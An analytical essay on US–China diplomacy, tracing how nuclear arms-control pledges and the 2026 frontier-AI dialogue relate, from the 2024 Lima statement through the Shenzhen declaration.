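China's main objection to nuclear arms talks is that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420, according to UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*. On 15 October Trump told Newsmax that he was discussing denuclearization with China and Russia. The next day Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, replied that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, as Lianhe Zaobao, a Singaporean newspaper, reported. Chinese officials say that the United States and Russia have "special and primary responsibilities" and should cut their arsenals first.

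On the morning of the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States got rid of 2,000 weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). He was paraphrasing on television, so the figure may be imprecise. If his account is right, China is asking for much less than equality, since a cut of that size would leave the United States with about 3,040 warheads, almost five times China's current total.

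China also promises never to use nuclear weapons first. It repeated this promise in November 2025 in its first white paper on arms control in 20 years, but revealed little about why it is building so many more weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) notes. To reduce nuclear risk, Beijing wants all five permanent members of the UN Security Council to make the same promise. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports that critics consider this unenforceable and possibly counterproductive. Inspectors could not verify such a promise, and some American allies rely on the threat that Washington might use nuclear weapons first. Kissinger objected to a similar Soviet proposal in 1972 because allies relied on that threat.

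Like a no-first-use pledge, the human-control pledge describes how a state would decide to use its weapons, without requiring it to reveal or give up any. The pledge Washington requested was therefore closer to China's own style of arms control than a count of warheads would be.

Secrecy matters more to the country with fewer weapons. An enemy that knew where all 620 of China's warheads were might hope to destroy most of them in a first strike and shoot down the rest. A country with 5,000 can reveal more and still expect enough to survive. American officials tend to see openness as a way to build trust, while a Chinese planner may think it helps an enemy find targets. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thought detailed openness from Beijing was never likely. But the need to protect warheads explains secrecy about their locations better than secrecy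 about plans, since China could announce how many it wants by 2035 without revealing where any of them are.

### The suspension of July 2024

American and Chinese officials held arms control consultations in Washington on 6 November 2023. The Americans hoped to learn more about China's present and future forces, but one senior official complained afterwards that they had learned nothing new (Kulacki, 2024, *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*). The following January, a White House official was still urging Beijing to respond to "some of our more substantive ideas on risk reduction" (*China says halted nuclear arms talks with US*).

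On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, another foreign ministry spokesman, announced that China would "hold off" on a new round of nuclear arms talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) reported that he held the United States entirely responsible. The State Department replied that linking the talks to Taiwan arms sales undermined stability and made an arms race more likely.

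Arms sales to Taiwan don't fully explain Beijing's decision to suspend the nuclear talks. The State Department had approved four packages since the November 2023 meeting, worth about $1 billion in total by the figures in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024). But in August 2023 the Biden administration had told Congress that it would, for the first time, help pay for an arms transfer to Taiwan, and Chinese officials still came to Washington three months later.

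Kulacki works on East Asia for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of nuclear weapons. He thinks disappointment with the talks themselves also mattered. Lin had complained about other American actions besides the arms sales, and the Chinese delegation apparently saw no sign that Washington would stop treating China as a strategic competitor. Four months after the official talks, Chinese and American specialists met unofficially in Shanghai. Hu Side, a former director of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, led the Chinese side, which told the Americans that China was not seeking as many weapons as the United States.

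One Chinese specialist who had long taken part in such meetings said afterwards that he had "lost heart" and blamed the United States. Chinese participants' views reached senior officials, and Kulacki thinks they very likely influenced the suspension. His inference fits the timing at least as well as the arms sales do.

Whatever the reason, Beijing could suspend the talks without losing much. Washington wanted information from them, while China mainly wanted a change in American policy that arms control officials could not deliver. Because China expected less from the talks, it could more easily use their suspension as a punishment.

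### The three-power declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Its four points concern UN reform, supplies of petroleum products, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear weapons. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". They did not set a date or an agenda, or name the officials who would take part.

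Xinhua's full text of the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI. Washington and Beijing could have offered the line about human control that they had already used in Lima, though Russia would have had to accept it too. The leaders met for little more than an hour and the text is short, so the omission does not mean that anyone objected. But anyone who wants to discuss AI in the promised nuclear dialogue will first have to get it onto the agenda.

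The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's statement for the meeting called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals before it negotiates. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, still describes this as China's position. Kang is probably right, because Mao had repeated the demand five weeks earlier and Xi, as host of a peace summit, had an obvious reason not to open by criticizing both guests. Xi could also accept this text without dropping the demand, since a dialogue about risks doesn't require anyone to cut weapons.

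That distinction leaves some room for progress. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that China, Russia and the United States could promise to notify each other before missile launches. Russia already has separate agreements to do this with the other two. China has refused to commit to new agreements of this kind, though it voluntarily warned Washington before tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. It seems willing to give notice but dislikes being obliged to. Voluntary notices can be as short or as late as Beijing likes, and the one in July 2026 was reportedly late.

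A more ambitious idea is for the United States, Russia and China each to observe the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers from New START, the last American–Russian arms treaty, which expired in February 2026. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China is unlikely to pass 700 even if it fills all its launchers. An equal ceiling would address China's complaint about locking in American superiority, but without inspections, none of the three could be sure the others were complying.

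### Why China accepted the Lima statement

China accepted the Lima sentence four months after it suspended the arms control consultations. In between, in October 2024, Washington approved an arms package for Taiwan worth about $2 billion, roughly twice as much as the four packages before the suspension. So accepting the sentence was not a sign that Beijing had changed its mind about nuclear talks or dropped its objection to the sales.

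American officials had asked for such a pledge for some time. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly invited China and Russia to match the American promise of human control. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* suggests a possible reason for China's reluctance. The United States had already made the promise by itself, so China would have been adopting an American rule without getting any new concession in return.

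The Lima summit offered China a better format because the two presidents affirmed the principle together, which let Xi appear as its co-author. Biden had only two months left in office, so Xi could give him a parting success without committing to a long negotiation. Xi may also have wanted to show the incoming Trump administration that China was a responsible partner. These motives are guesses, and neither government has published anything that would confirm them.

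A better explanation is that the sentence required little of Beijing, which did not have to reveal a number, admit an inspector or send a delegation. This also fits Beijing's refusal to accept the broader wording in Seoul.

Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, warned a year before Lima that the two sides "may not be there yet" on a formal AI agreement (Breaking Defense). The Lima statement does not really contradict him, because it is one unsigned sentence in two separate accounts. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* also calls it narrow and non-binding, but claims it was more than the two governments had agreed on any other shared problem in fifteen years. That claim is too generous, because the two governments announced climate targets together in 2014, with numbers and dates, and their 2015 agreement on malicious cyber activity at least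 gave officials procedures to follow.

### What China wants on frontier AI

After Xi's September visit, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the new dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and said China wanted the UN to have a central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). These statements are compatible if Beijing sees the talks as a supplement to UN rules, but they are harder to reconcile with the American position that the dialogue must not lead toward global governance.

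The UN suits China because every country has one vote in the General Assembly. America's lead in chips and models counts for less there, and China has good relations with many developing countries. China proposed the Assembly's 2024 resolution on helping countries build their AI capacity. The members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian bloc that includes China, Russia and India, cited that resolution in a 2025 declaration quoted in Friends of Socialist China's *Tianjin Declaration advances roadmap for Shanghai Cooperation Organisation*.

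China seems to want the UN to set rules for AI, in which America leads, but not to examine Chinese nuclear systems. In its 2025 white paper, China promised to uphold an arms control system "with the United Nations at its core", according to Asia News Network's *China releases white paper on arms control in new era*. Yet it did not support the General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command and control in late 2025.

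When Beijing refers to access to technology, it means its own access as well as that of poorer countries. Chinese officials regard the American chip controls as an attempt to hold back China's development. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump and Putin that their countries should "not pursue decoupling and breaking chains", which covers chips without naming them (Kang).

The foreign ministry has dismissed calls to slow AI development as "fearmongering," an objection similar to the one it makes to a limit on warheads. In both cases, Beijing complains that the leading country wants to stop the race while it is ahead. But it proposes different remedies, asking Washington to cut its warheads but to share its AI technology.

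The two governments share at least one fear, that AI models will reach non-state actors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit* reports that, as Trump ended his visit to Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said the two governments would "set up a protocol" to prevent this. By the American account, then, AI was part of the diplomacy around the summit, though the main announced result was a trade body. In September Bessent again listed non-state actors as a possible subject for talks, this time because AI might help them with cyberattacks or biological weapons. He also listed AI agents that nobody can control.

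### What each side asked for in Geneva

The first official AI talks, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, had already exposed the main disagreement. The Americans, led by Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, wanted to discuss safety and risk management and raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side, led by Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America, protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI.

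Neither delegation could easily grant what the other asked for. Chhabra and Center were not going to lift chip controls at a safety meeting, and Yang could not admit that his government misused AI. The two countries issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

By September 2026 China had not dropped its demand on chips, but the demand no longer blocked an agreement. Bessent kept chips out of his proposal, and Beijing still accepted a dialogue and an incident channel. It may have decided that it could raise chips later, in talks led by officials who also handle trade. It may also have become more worried about AI incidents after that summer's break-ins. The terms of the agreement do not show which mattered more.

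### Who would negotiate for China

Different Chinese bodies would have to carry out different agreements, which affects what the people at the table can promise.

| Possible agreement | Who in China would have to act |
|---|---|
| A sentence about human control of nuclear weapons | Xi, with the foreign ministry drafting |
| Rules for doubtful missile warnings, or notice of launches | The Central Military Commission and the armed forces |
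| Testing frontier models before release | The Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry and standards committees |
| Warnings about AI incidents | A technical office that can reach senior leaders quickly |
| A bargain over chips and tariffs | Vice-premier He Lifeng and the commerce ministry |

The foreign ministry's arms control department led the nuclear consultations of November 2023. But the Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi chairs, commands the armed forces, including the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. A diplomat can repeat the no-first-use policy but probably cannot describe how a warning center uses software, even if he knows. The officers who know have little reason to volunteer anything. Xi replaced the Rocket Force's commander and its senior political officer in 2023, and after that, officers will not want to risk telling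 the Americans too much.

This makes a sentence in a summit statement much easier to get than a working agreement. Xi can approve a principle himself without any department having to change what it does. A rule about false warnings would require the foreign ministry and the military to agree on a position, and then officers to explain at least some of their procedures to Americans. The separate talks on military crisis communications would be a better place to start on such a rule, because a military officer led the Chinese side there.

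Knowledge of frontier AI is in civilian hands. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, reviews AI services before companies offer them to the public. The industry ministry oversees the technology companies and receives reports of software flaws, while the science ministry supports research. Officials from all three went to Geneva with economic planners and staff from the party's foreign affairs office. So many offices are slow to agree, but together they could order a Chinese company to run a test or report an accident.

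Trade officials lead the 2026 dialogue instead. He Lifeng has more authority than Yang had and can settle disputes between ministries. But he also negotiates over tariffs and rare earths, minerals that China supplies to electronics makers, so he could easily make safety measures part of a larger bargain. That could produce an agreement quickly or delay one for months. Regulators meeting on their own would have less to bargain with, and might find it easier to agree on what counts as an incident.

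Sun Xiaobo, who led the Chinese side in the 2023 nuclear talks, shares a name with the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs in 2026 and is almost certainly the same man. If so, one senior diplomat has dealt with both subjects, which is more continuity than the separate channels suggest, but he could not speak for the Rocket Force or give orders to an AI laboratory.

### A real concern, or a way to gain status and chips

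Some Americans suspect that Beijing talks about AI safety mainly to be treated as an equal and to weaken the chip controls. Others think Chinese leaders are worried about the technology. China's behavior partly supports both views.

Beijing clearly cares about status. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to base in Shanghai. The State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, has a chapter titled "Leading International Security Governance in Emerging Fields", and AI is one of those fields. The Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* interprets the white paper as a bid to shape rules rather than follow them. In Shenzhen, Xi called China, Russia and the United States the main victors of the Second World War, which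 put China in a select group with special duties. A dialogue between only Washington and Beijing gives China similar standing in AI, even if it produces no safety measures.

There is also good evidence that Beijing wants looser chip controls, but weaker evidence that it uses safety talks to get them. It did complain about the controls when the two sides met in Geneva. Yet it agreed to the 2026 dialogue without any concession, and Xi discussed AI with Trump three days after Washington had tightened the controls again. In July 2024, by contrast, Beijing suspended nuclear talks over a grievance about Taiwan. This suggests that it valued the AI talks as more than a bargaining chip. The comparison would be weaker if China turned out to have delayed the working session planned for late November in protest at the new controls.

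China's domestic rules for AI agents are the best evidence that Beijing is really concerned about AI risk. Foreigners pay little attention to most of these rules, so they would be an inefficient way to seek status abroad. However, they may reflect a wish for political control more than a fear of superintelligence.

Different offices probably have different motives. A standards official may worry about runaway AI agents, while a diplomat may want China credited with helping write the rules and a trade negotiator may want Nvidia's chips. Xi can want all of these at once. It is therefore more useful for an American negotiator to know which office will make the final decision on a given clause than to identify a single motive for Beijing.

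Bessent's protocol on non-state actors would be a harder test of Beijing's concern about AI risk than anything it has accepted so far. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a criminal group can download and run them. A rule that kept dangerous models private would hurt these developers more than it would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic, which already keep their best models private. It would also conflict with China's promise of access for poorer countries, since free models are the most practical form of access it offers. If Beijing accepted such a rule without demanding chips in return, the most likely reason would be concern about the danger. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because a sincerely worried government might still think the rule was designed to help American companies.

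## Whether either kind of talks has led to the other since 2024

Supporters of starting with nuclear weapons hoped that the Lima statement would lead to broader agreements on AI. The United States and China had a dialogue on frontier AI less than two years later, but the officials who set it up gave other reasons for it. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions came after that dialogue had begun. The evidence that general AI talks helped produce the military promises is slightly better than the evidence that the nuclear promise helped produce the talks.

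### What carry-over would look like

Four kinds of evidence would suggest that one agreement had helped bring about another:

- Officials cite the first agreement when they explain the second.
- The same people or offices work on both.
- The second agreement reuses wording from the first.
- Officials hold follow-up meetings on the first agreement and take up the second subject there.

Follow-up meetings would be the best evidence because they would show how one agreement led to the next. Reused wording is weaker evidence, since two officials who had never met could both write "human control". The Trump administration's silence about the 2024 Lima agreement is hard to interpret, because its officials had little reason to credit an agreement that Biden made. Chinese officials didn't have that motive for silence, since Xi took part in both the 2024 and the 2026 agreements.

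### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

In 2024, general AI talks came before the nuclear pledge. When Biden and Xi met in Woodside in November 2023, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about an emergency line for AI, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The two sides authorized the talks that took place in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended recalled that the Americans arrived with high hopes and that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic. The meeting produced no cooperation project or new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

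The Lima statement followed six months after Geneva. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) describes it as the result of "a year of grinding diplomacy", which would have begun around the time of Woodside. A single diplomatic effort may therefore have led to both Geneva and Lima, and nuclear weapons may have been the subject on which it could still make progress after Geneva went badly.

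This would be a clearer case of carry-over if the delegations in Geneva had discussed nuclear decisions, but Reuters' understanding in 2024 was that they had not. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) and Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* both describe the meeting as focused on military AI. The participants are better witnesses, and their account of an argument about runaway AI suggests that military uses were at most part of the agenda.

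### What followed Lima

In April 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* proposed an official dialogue on military AI that built on the Lima statement, which is the next step a supporter of starting with nuclear weapons would want. A year later, people were still making similar proposals. CNAS urged Trump to raise military AI with Xi in Beijing. An article republished by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition, suggested that the two leaders reaffirm the 2024 pledge and perhaps go further. Wang (2026), in *Could military AI use be on the agenda*, described more detailed discussion of the pledge as only a possibility.

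Officials may have held unreported talks on nuclear AI, but these writers would probably have mentioned a working group or a second text if they had known of one. Beijing had also suspended the nuclear arms consultations, the most obvious forum for a follow-up, four months before Lima. Tech Policy Press reports that the official AI dialogue had not resumed by the eve of the Beijing summit either.

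### How officials prepared the 2026 dialogue

The push for new talks began with Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 that its frontier model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and would not be released publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* reports that before the Beijing summit in May, White House officials acknowledged that systems like Mythos made a "channel of communication" with China essential. The article mentions the 2024 nuclear pledge only as background from the reporter.

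Bessent was already leading the American side by then, according to Reuters' *US China weigh launch of official discussions on AI*. China had suggested a formal dialogue led by him and Liao Min, its vice finance minister. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the two sides planned to discuss unexpected behavior by AI models, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools.

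On 13 May Bessent met He Lifeng at Incheon airport in South Korea to prepare for the summit, according to *Top US, Chinese officials hold talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (Daily Sabah, 2026). The next day, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the two delegations were discussing AI guardrails in Beijing. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI.

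The frontier dialogue dates from the Beijing summit in May, so that summit was a step in AI diplomacy as well as a trade summit. In Washington in September, the two leaders made the arrangement more specific and added the incident channel.

Bessent had said in May that meetings could start within four to eight weeks, but they started about four months later. In July five people told Reuters that the talks would happen in September, according to The Standard's *US China to hold AI talks in September sources say*. Bessent, He and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, held a video call that month to prepare for Xi's visit. Bessent's statement afterwards, quoted in Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026), covers rare earths, farm goods and the new trade and investment boards, but not AI.

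Unofficial contacts helped in the meantime. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reports that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs the Track 2 talks on AI, sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals. In late August, both sides discussed AI guardrails in Beijing at a Track 1.5 meeting, which mixes officials with outside experts. Around the same time, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met China's science minister at a G20 event in the United States.

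Bessent and He finally held their session in New York on 20 September. They agreed to set up the dialogue, and Bessent proposed a way for the two sides to notify each other of national security incidents, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying the officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing". Sputnik reported that he told an American audience in November that the dialogue had come about at "President Trump's direction".

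The officials quoted in this coverage gave Mythos, non-state actors and shared risks as reasons for the dialogue, and none cited Lima. News articles leave out most of what officials say, so someone may have cited it privately. Responsibility also moved from national security and foreign policy officials in 2024 to finance and trade officials in 2026. The only clear personal link is Sun Xiaobo, a Chinese diplomat who has apparently handled both nuclear arms control and AI, and nobody has reported that he helped plan the New York session.

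The unofficial contacts are better evidence that one set of talks can lead to another, but the link they show is within frontier AI. People who had spent years in unofficial AI talks helped prepare official ones before Geneva and again in 2026.

### Explaining the timing

The agent incidents of summer 2026 cannot be why the two governments agreed to talk, because the Hugging Face attack took place in July, two months after the Beijing summit. The idea of an emergency line also predates the attack. Xi had shown interest in one at Woodside, and analysts suggested an AI hotline again in May 2026. One of them, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, proposed a no-blame hotline for suspected AI incidents.

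The incidents probably made an old proposal urgent. Chen reports that by early September Washington wanted to discuss how to monitor cyberattacks by AI and was suggesting that American and Chinese laboratories share information to prevent them. China's cyberspace regulator had just warned publicly of "extreme AI loss of control risks", a very different attitude from the one the Americans met in Geneva. That change had begun before Lima, with the safety framework that Chinese standards officials published in September 2024.

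The trade truce helps explain why Bessent and He ran the talks, but not why they took up AI. In October 2025 the two countries had lowered tariffs and export restrictions under a truce that was due to expire in November 2026, so Bessent and He had to keep meeting anyway and could add AI to their agenda without creating a new channel. But they could have met just as often without discussing AI.

The leaders' wish for results explains the deadlines. According to Chen's sources, Chinese officials repeatedly told their American counterparts that the AI talks mattered and saw them as a major product of the September summit. With four meetings between Trump and Xi planned or expected in 2026, officials needed a steady supply of announcements. A scholarly account from Fudan University describes AI as part of the leaders' broader effort to build a relationship of "strategic stability". If so, that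 effort would be improving relations on AI, trade and military contacts, and progress in one area would not necessarily help the others.

Asia Times (2026) reports another theory from Chinese state media and commentators, who claimed that Washington asked for talks because it feared losing its lead, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July. The partnerships came too late to explain an agreement made in May. That fear could still have contributed to the May agreement, but Bessent gave the opposite account in Beijing, saying that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead.

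Mythos gave both governments a reason to talk, the trade officials provided a channel, and the summits set deadlines. Together, these would probably have produced the dialogue even without Biden and Xi's Lima statement. The article republished by CNDP India makes the best case that the statement still helped, arguing that it "demonstrated that agreement was possible" on AI between major powers. That could have made officials more willing to try again, though such an effect would be hard to detect. But the Geneva talks were a closer precedent for talks on AI risk in general, and they mostly showed officials what to avoid. Rush Doshi, who led the American side of the earlier negotiations, blamed their limited results partly on Beijing's decision to send its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency.

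### From the AI dialogue to military decisions

The Shenzhen understanding is more closely connected to the frontier dialogue than to Lima. Bessent led the dialogue and announced the understanding. On 10 November he said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, ChinaTechNews reported. Ten days later, he described an AI agreement from that meeting that was about military decisions.

If the frontier dialogue led to the military understanding, the order was the reverse of what supporters of starting with nuclear weapons expected. But the *Wall Street Journal* had listed autonomous weapons among the planned subjects in May, so military AI may have been part of the same talks from the start. In that case, one set of talks need not have led to another.

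The wording does not link Shenzhen to Lima. Bessent spoke of involvement rather than control, and Chinese officials had been applying Xi's phrase about human control to AI in general for months.

The understanding is also so general that Trump and Xi could have agreed on it in one conversation, whatever their officials had done before. VOA points out that no written statement from the summit includes it. Putin was even vaguer, saying the three leaders broadly agreed to pay attention to some uses of AI to prevent security threats, according to iDNES.cz's Czech news report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

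Experts who have commented since Shenzhen have mostly discussed what should happen next, not what led to the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council comes closest to explaining what produces limits on military AI. He supports the understanding, but told VOA that deadly AI mistakes will keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". If he is right, strict rules will result more from accidents than from any sequence of pledges.

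### How much two years can prove

Suppose someone sees a 30% chance that the Lima agreement helped bring about the 2026 dialogue. Suppose also that officials would publicly credit the agreement half the time if it had helped and a tenth of the time if it had not. These numbers are invented, but with them, the officials' silence should lower the estimate to about 19%. If Trump's officials would have credited a Biden agreement only 15% of the time even when it had helped, the estimate falls only to 29%. The silence is therefore weak evidence unless one gives a lot of weight to the Chinese side's silence.

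Researchers also cannot observe what would have happened between the United States and China without the Lima statement. The American president changed two months after the statement, and frontier AI advanced a great deal over the next two years. Either change could have hidden a real effect of the statement or made it seem to have an effect when it had none.

Carry-over from one kind of talks to the other could also be too small to detect but still matter, as in the earlier worked example. The record since 2024 can be evidence against a strong claim, such as that a nuclear pledge reliably leads to broader AI agreements within two years. It cannot establish that there is no carry-over, or that frontier talks produce more of it than nuclear talks.

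### Linking the talks or keeping them apart

If neither subject reliably leads to the other, the two governments have less reason to finish talks on one before starting talks on the other. Technology consultant Paul Triolo would put much of both on the same agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander report that he imagines a crisis mechanism with red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, model theft and "autonomous military escalation". A joint agenda would suit incidents that involve both subjects, such as a company's AI agent in a missile-warning network. It could also let negotiators trade concessions on one subject for concessions on the other.

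MacCarthy and Schonander instead want a narrow exchange between technical experts about testing models and reducing specific risks. They would exclude arms control, chip export controls and Chinese access to American models. Neither country would make its safety measures conditional on what the other did. MacCarthy and Schonander call this "parallel", a word they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. He uses it to mean that each country acts for its own reasons, not that nuclear and frontier talks should run side by side.

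They also offer the Lima statement as a model for what such an exchange might produce. In their view, the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each would have kept humans in control of its nuclear weapons anyway. That makes a similar statement on frontier AI easier to reach. It also helps explain why Lima may have done so little to advance talks on frontier AI, since neither government learned whether the other would keep a promise that required it to give something up.

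The main argument for separate tracks is that a dispute over one would not end the other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each track has an 80% chance of lasting the year. If the tracks are separate and fail independently, the chance of losing both is 4%. If they are linked so that a breakdown in one ends the other, that chance rises to 36%.

Linking the tracks might make each more likely to survive, however, because the leaders would have more to lose. If it raised each track's chance of survival to 90%, both would survive 81% of the time, compared with 64% if they were separate. The average number of surviving tracks would barely change, from 1.6 to 1.62, but the chance of losing both would still be 19%. A government that mainly wants some channel to remain open should therefore keep the tracks separate, while one that needs both subjects settled might reasonably link them.

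Talks on frontier AI are more closely tied to trade than to nuclear weapons. In early September, according to Chen's sources, Beijing was still considering Ding Xuexiang, a senior party leader who coordinates technology policy, as an alternative to He Lifeng for the AI talks. Choosing Ding might have kept the talks more separate from tariffs.

So far, trade disputes have not stopped the talks. In late July the Trump administration announced plans to ban Chinese robots and power inverters, and a source familiar with the trade talks told Axios that China's actions would have "consequences". The New York session still took place less than two months later. But both governments wanted a successful summit at the time, and they may protect the dialogue less carefully when no summit is near.

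The incident channel needs the most protection, because a warning is most useful when relations are bad. Washington and Beijing could agree in writing that the channel's staff will keep answering even if either government suspends the dialogue, the trade talks or military contacts. Beijing refused calls in 2022 and 2023, so American diplomats would have good reason to insist on such a clause.
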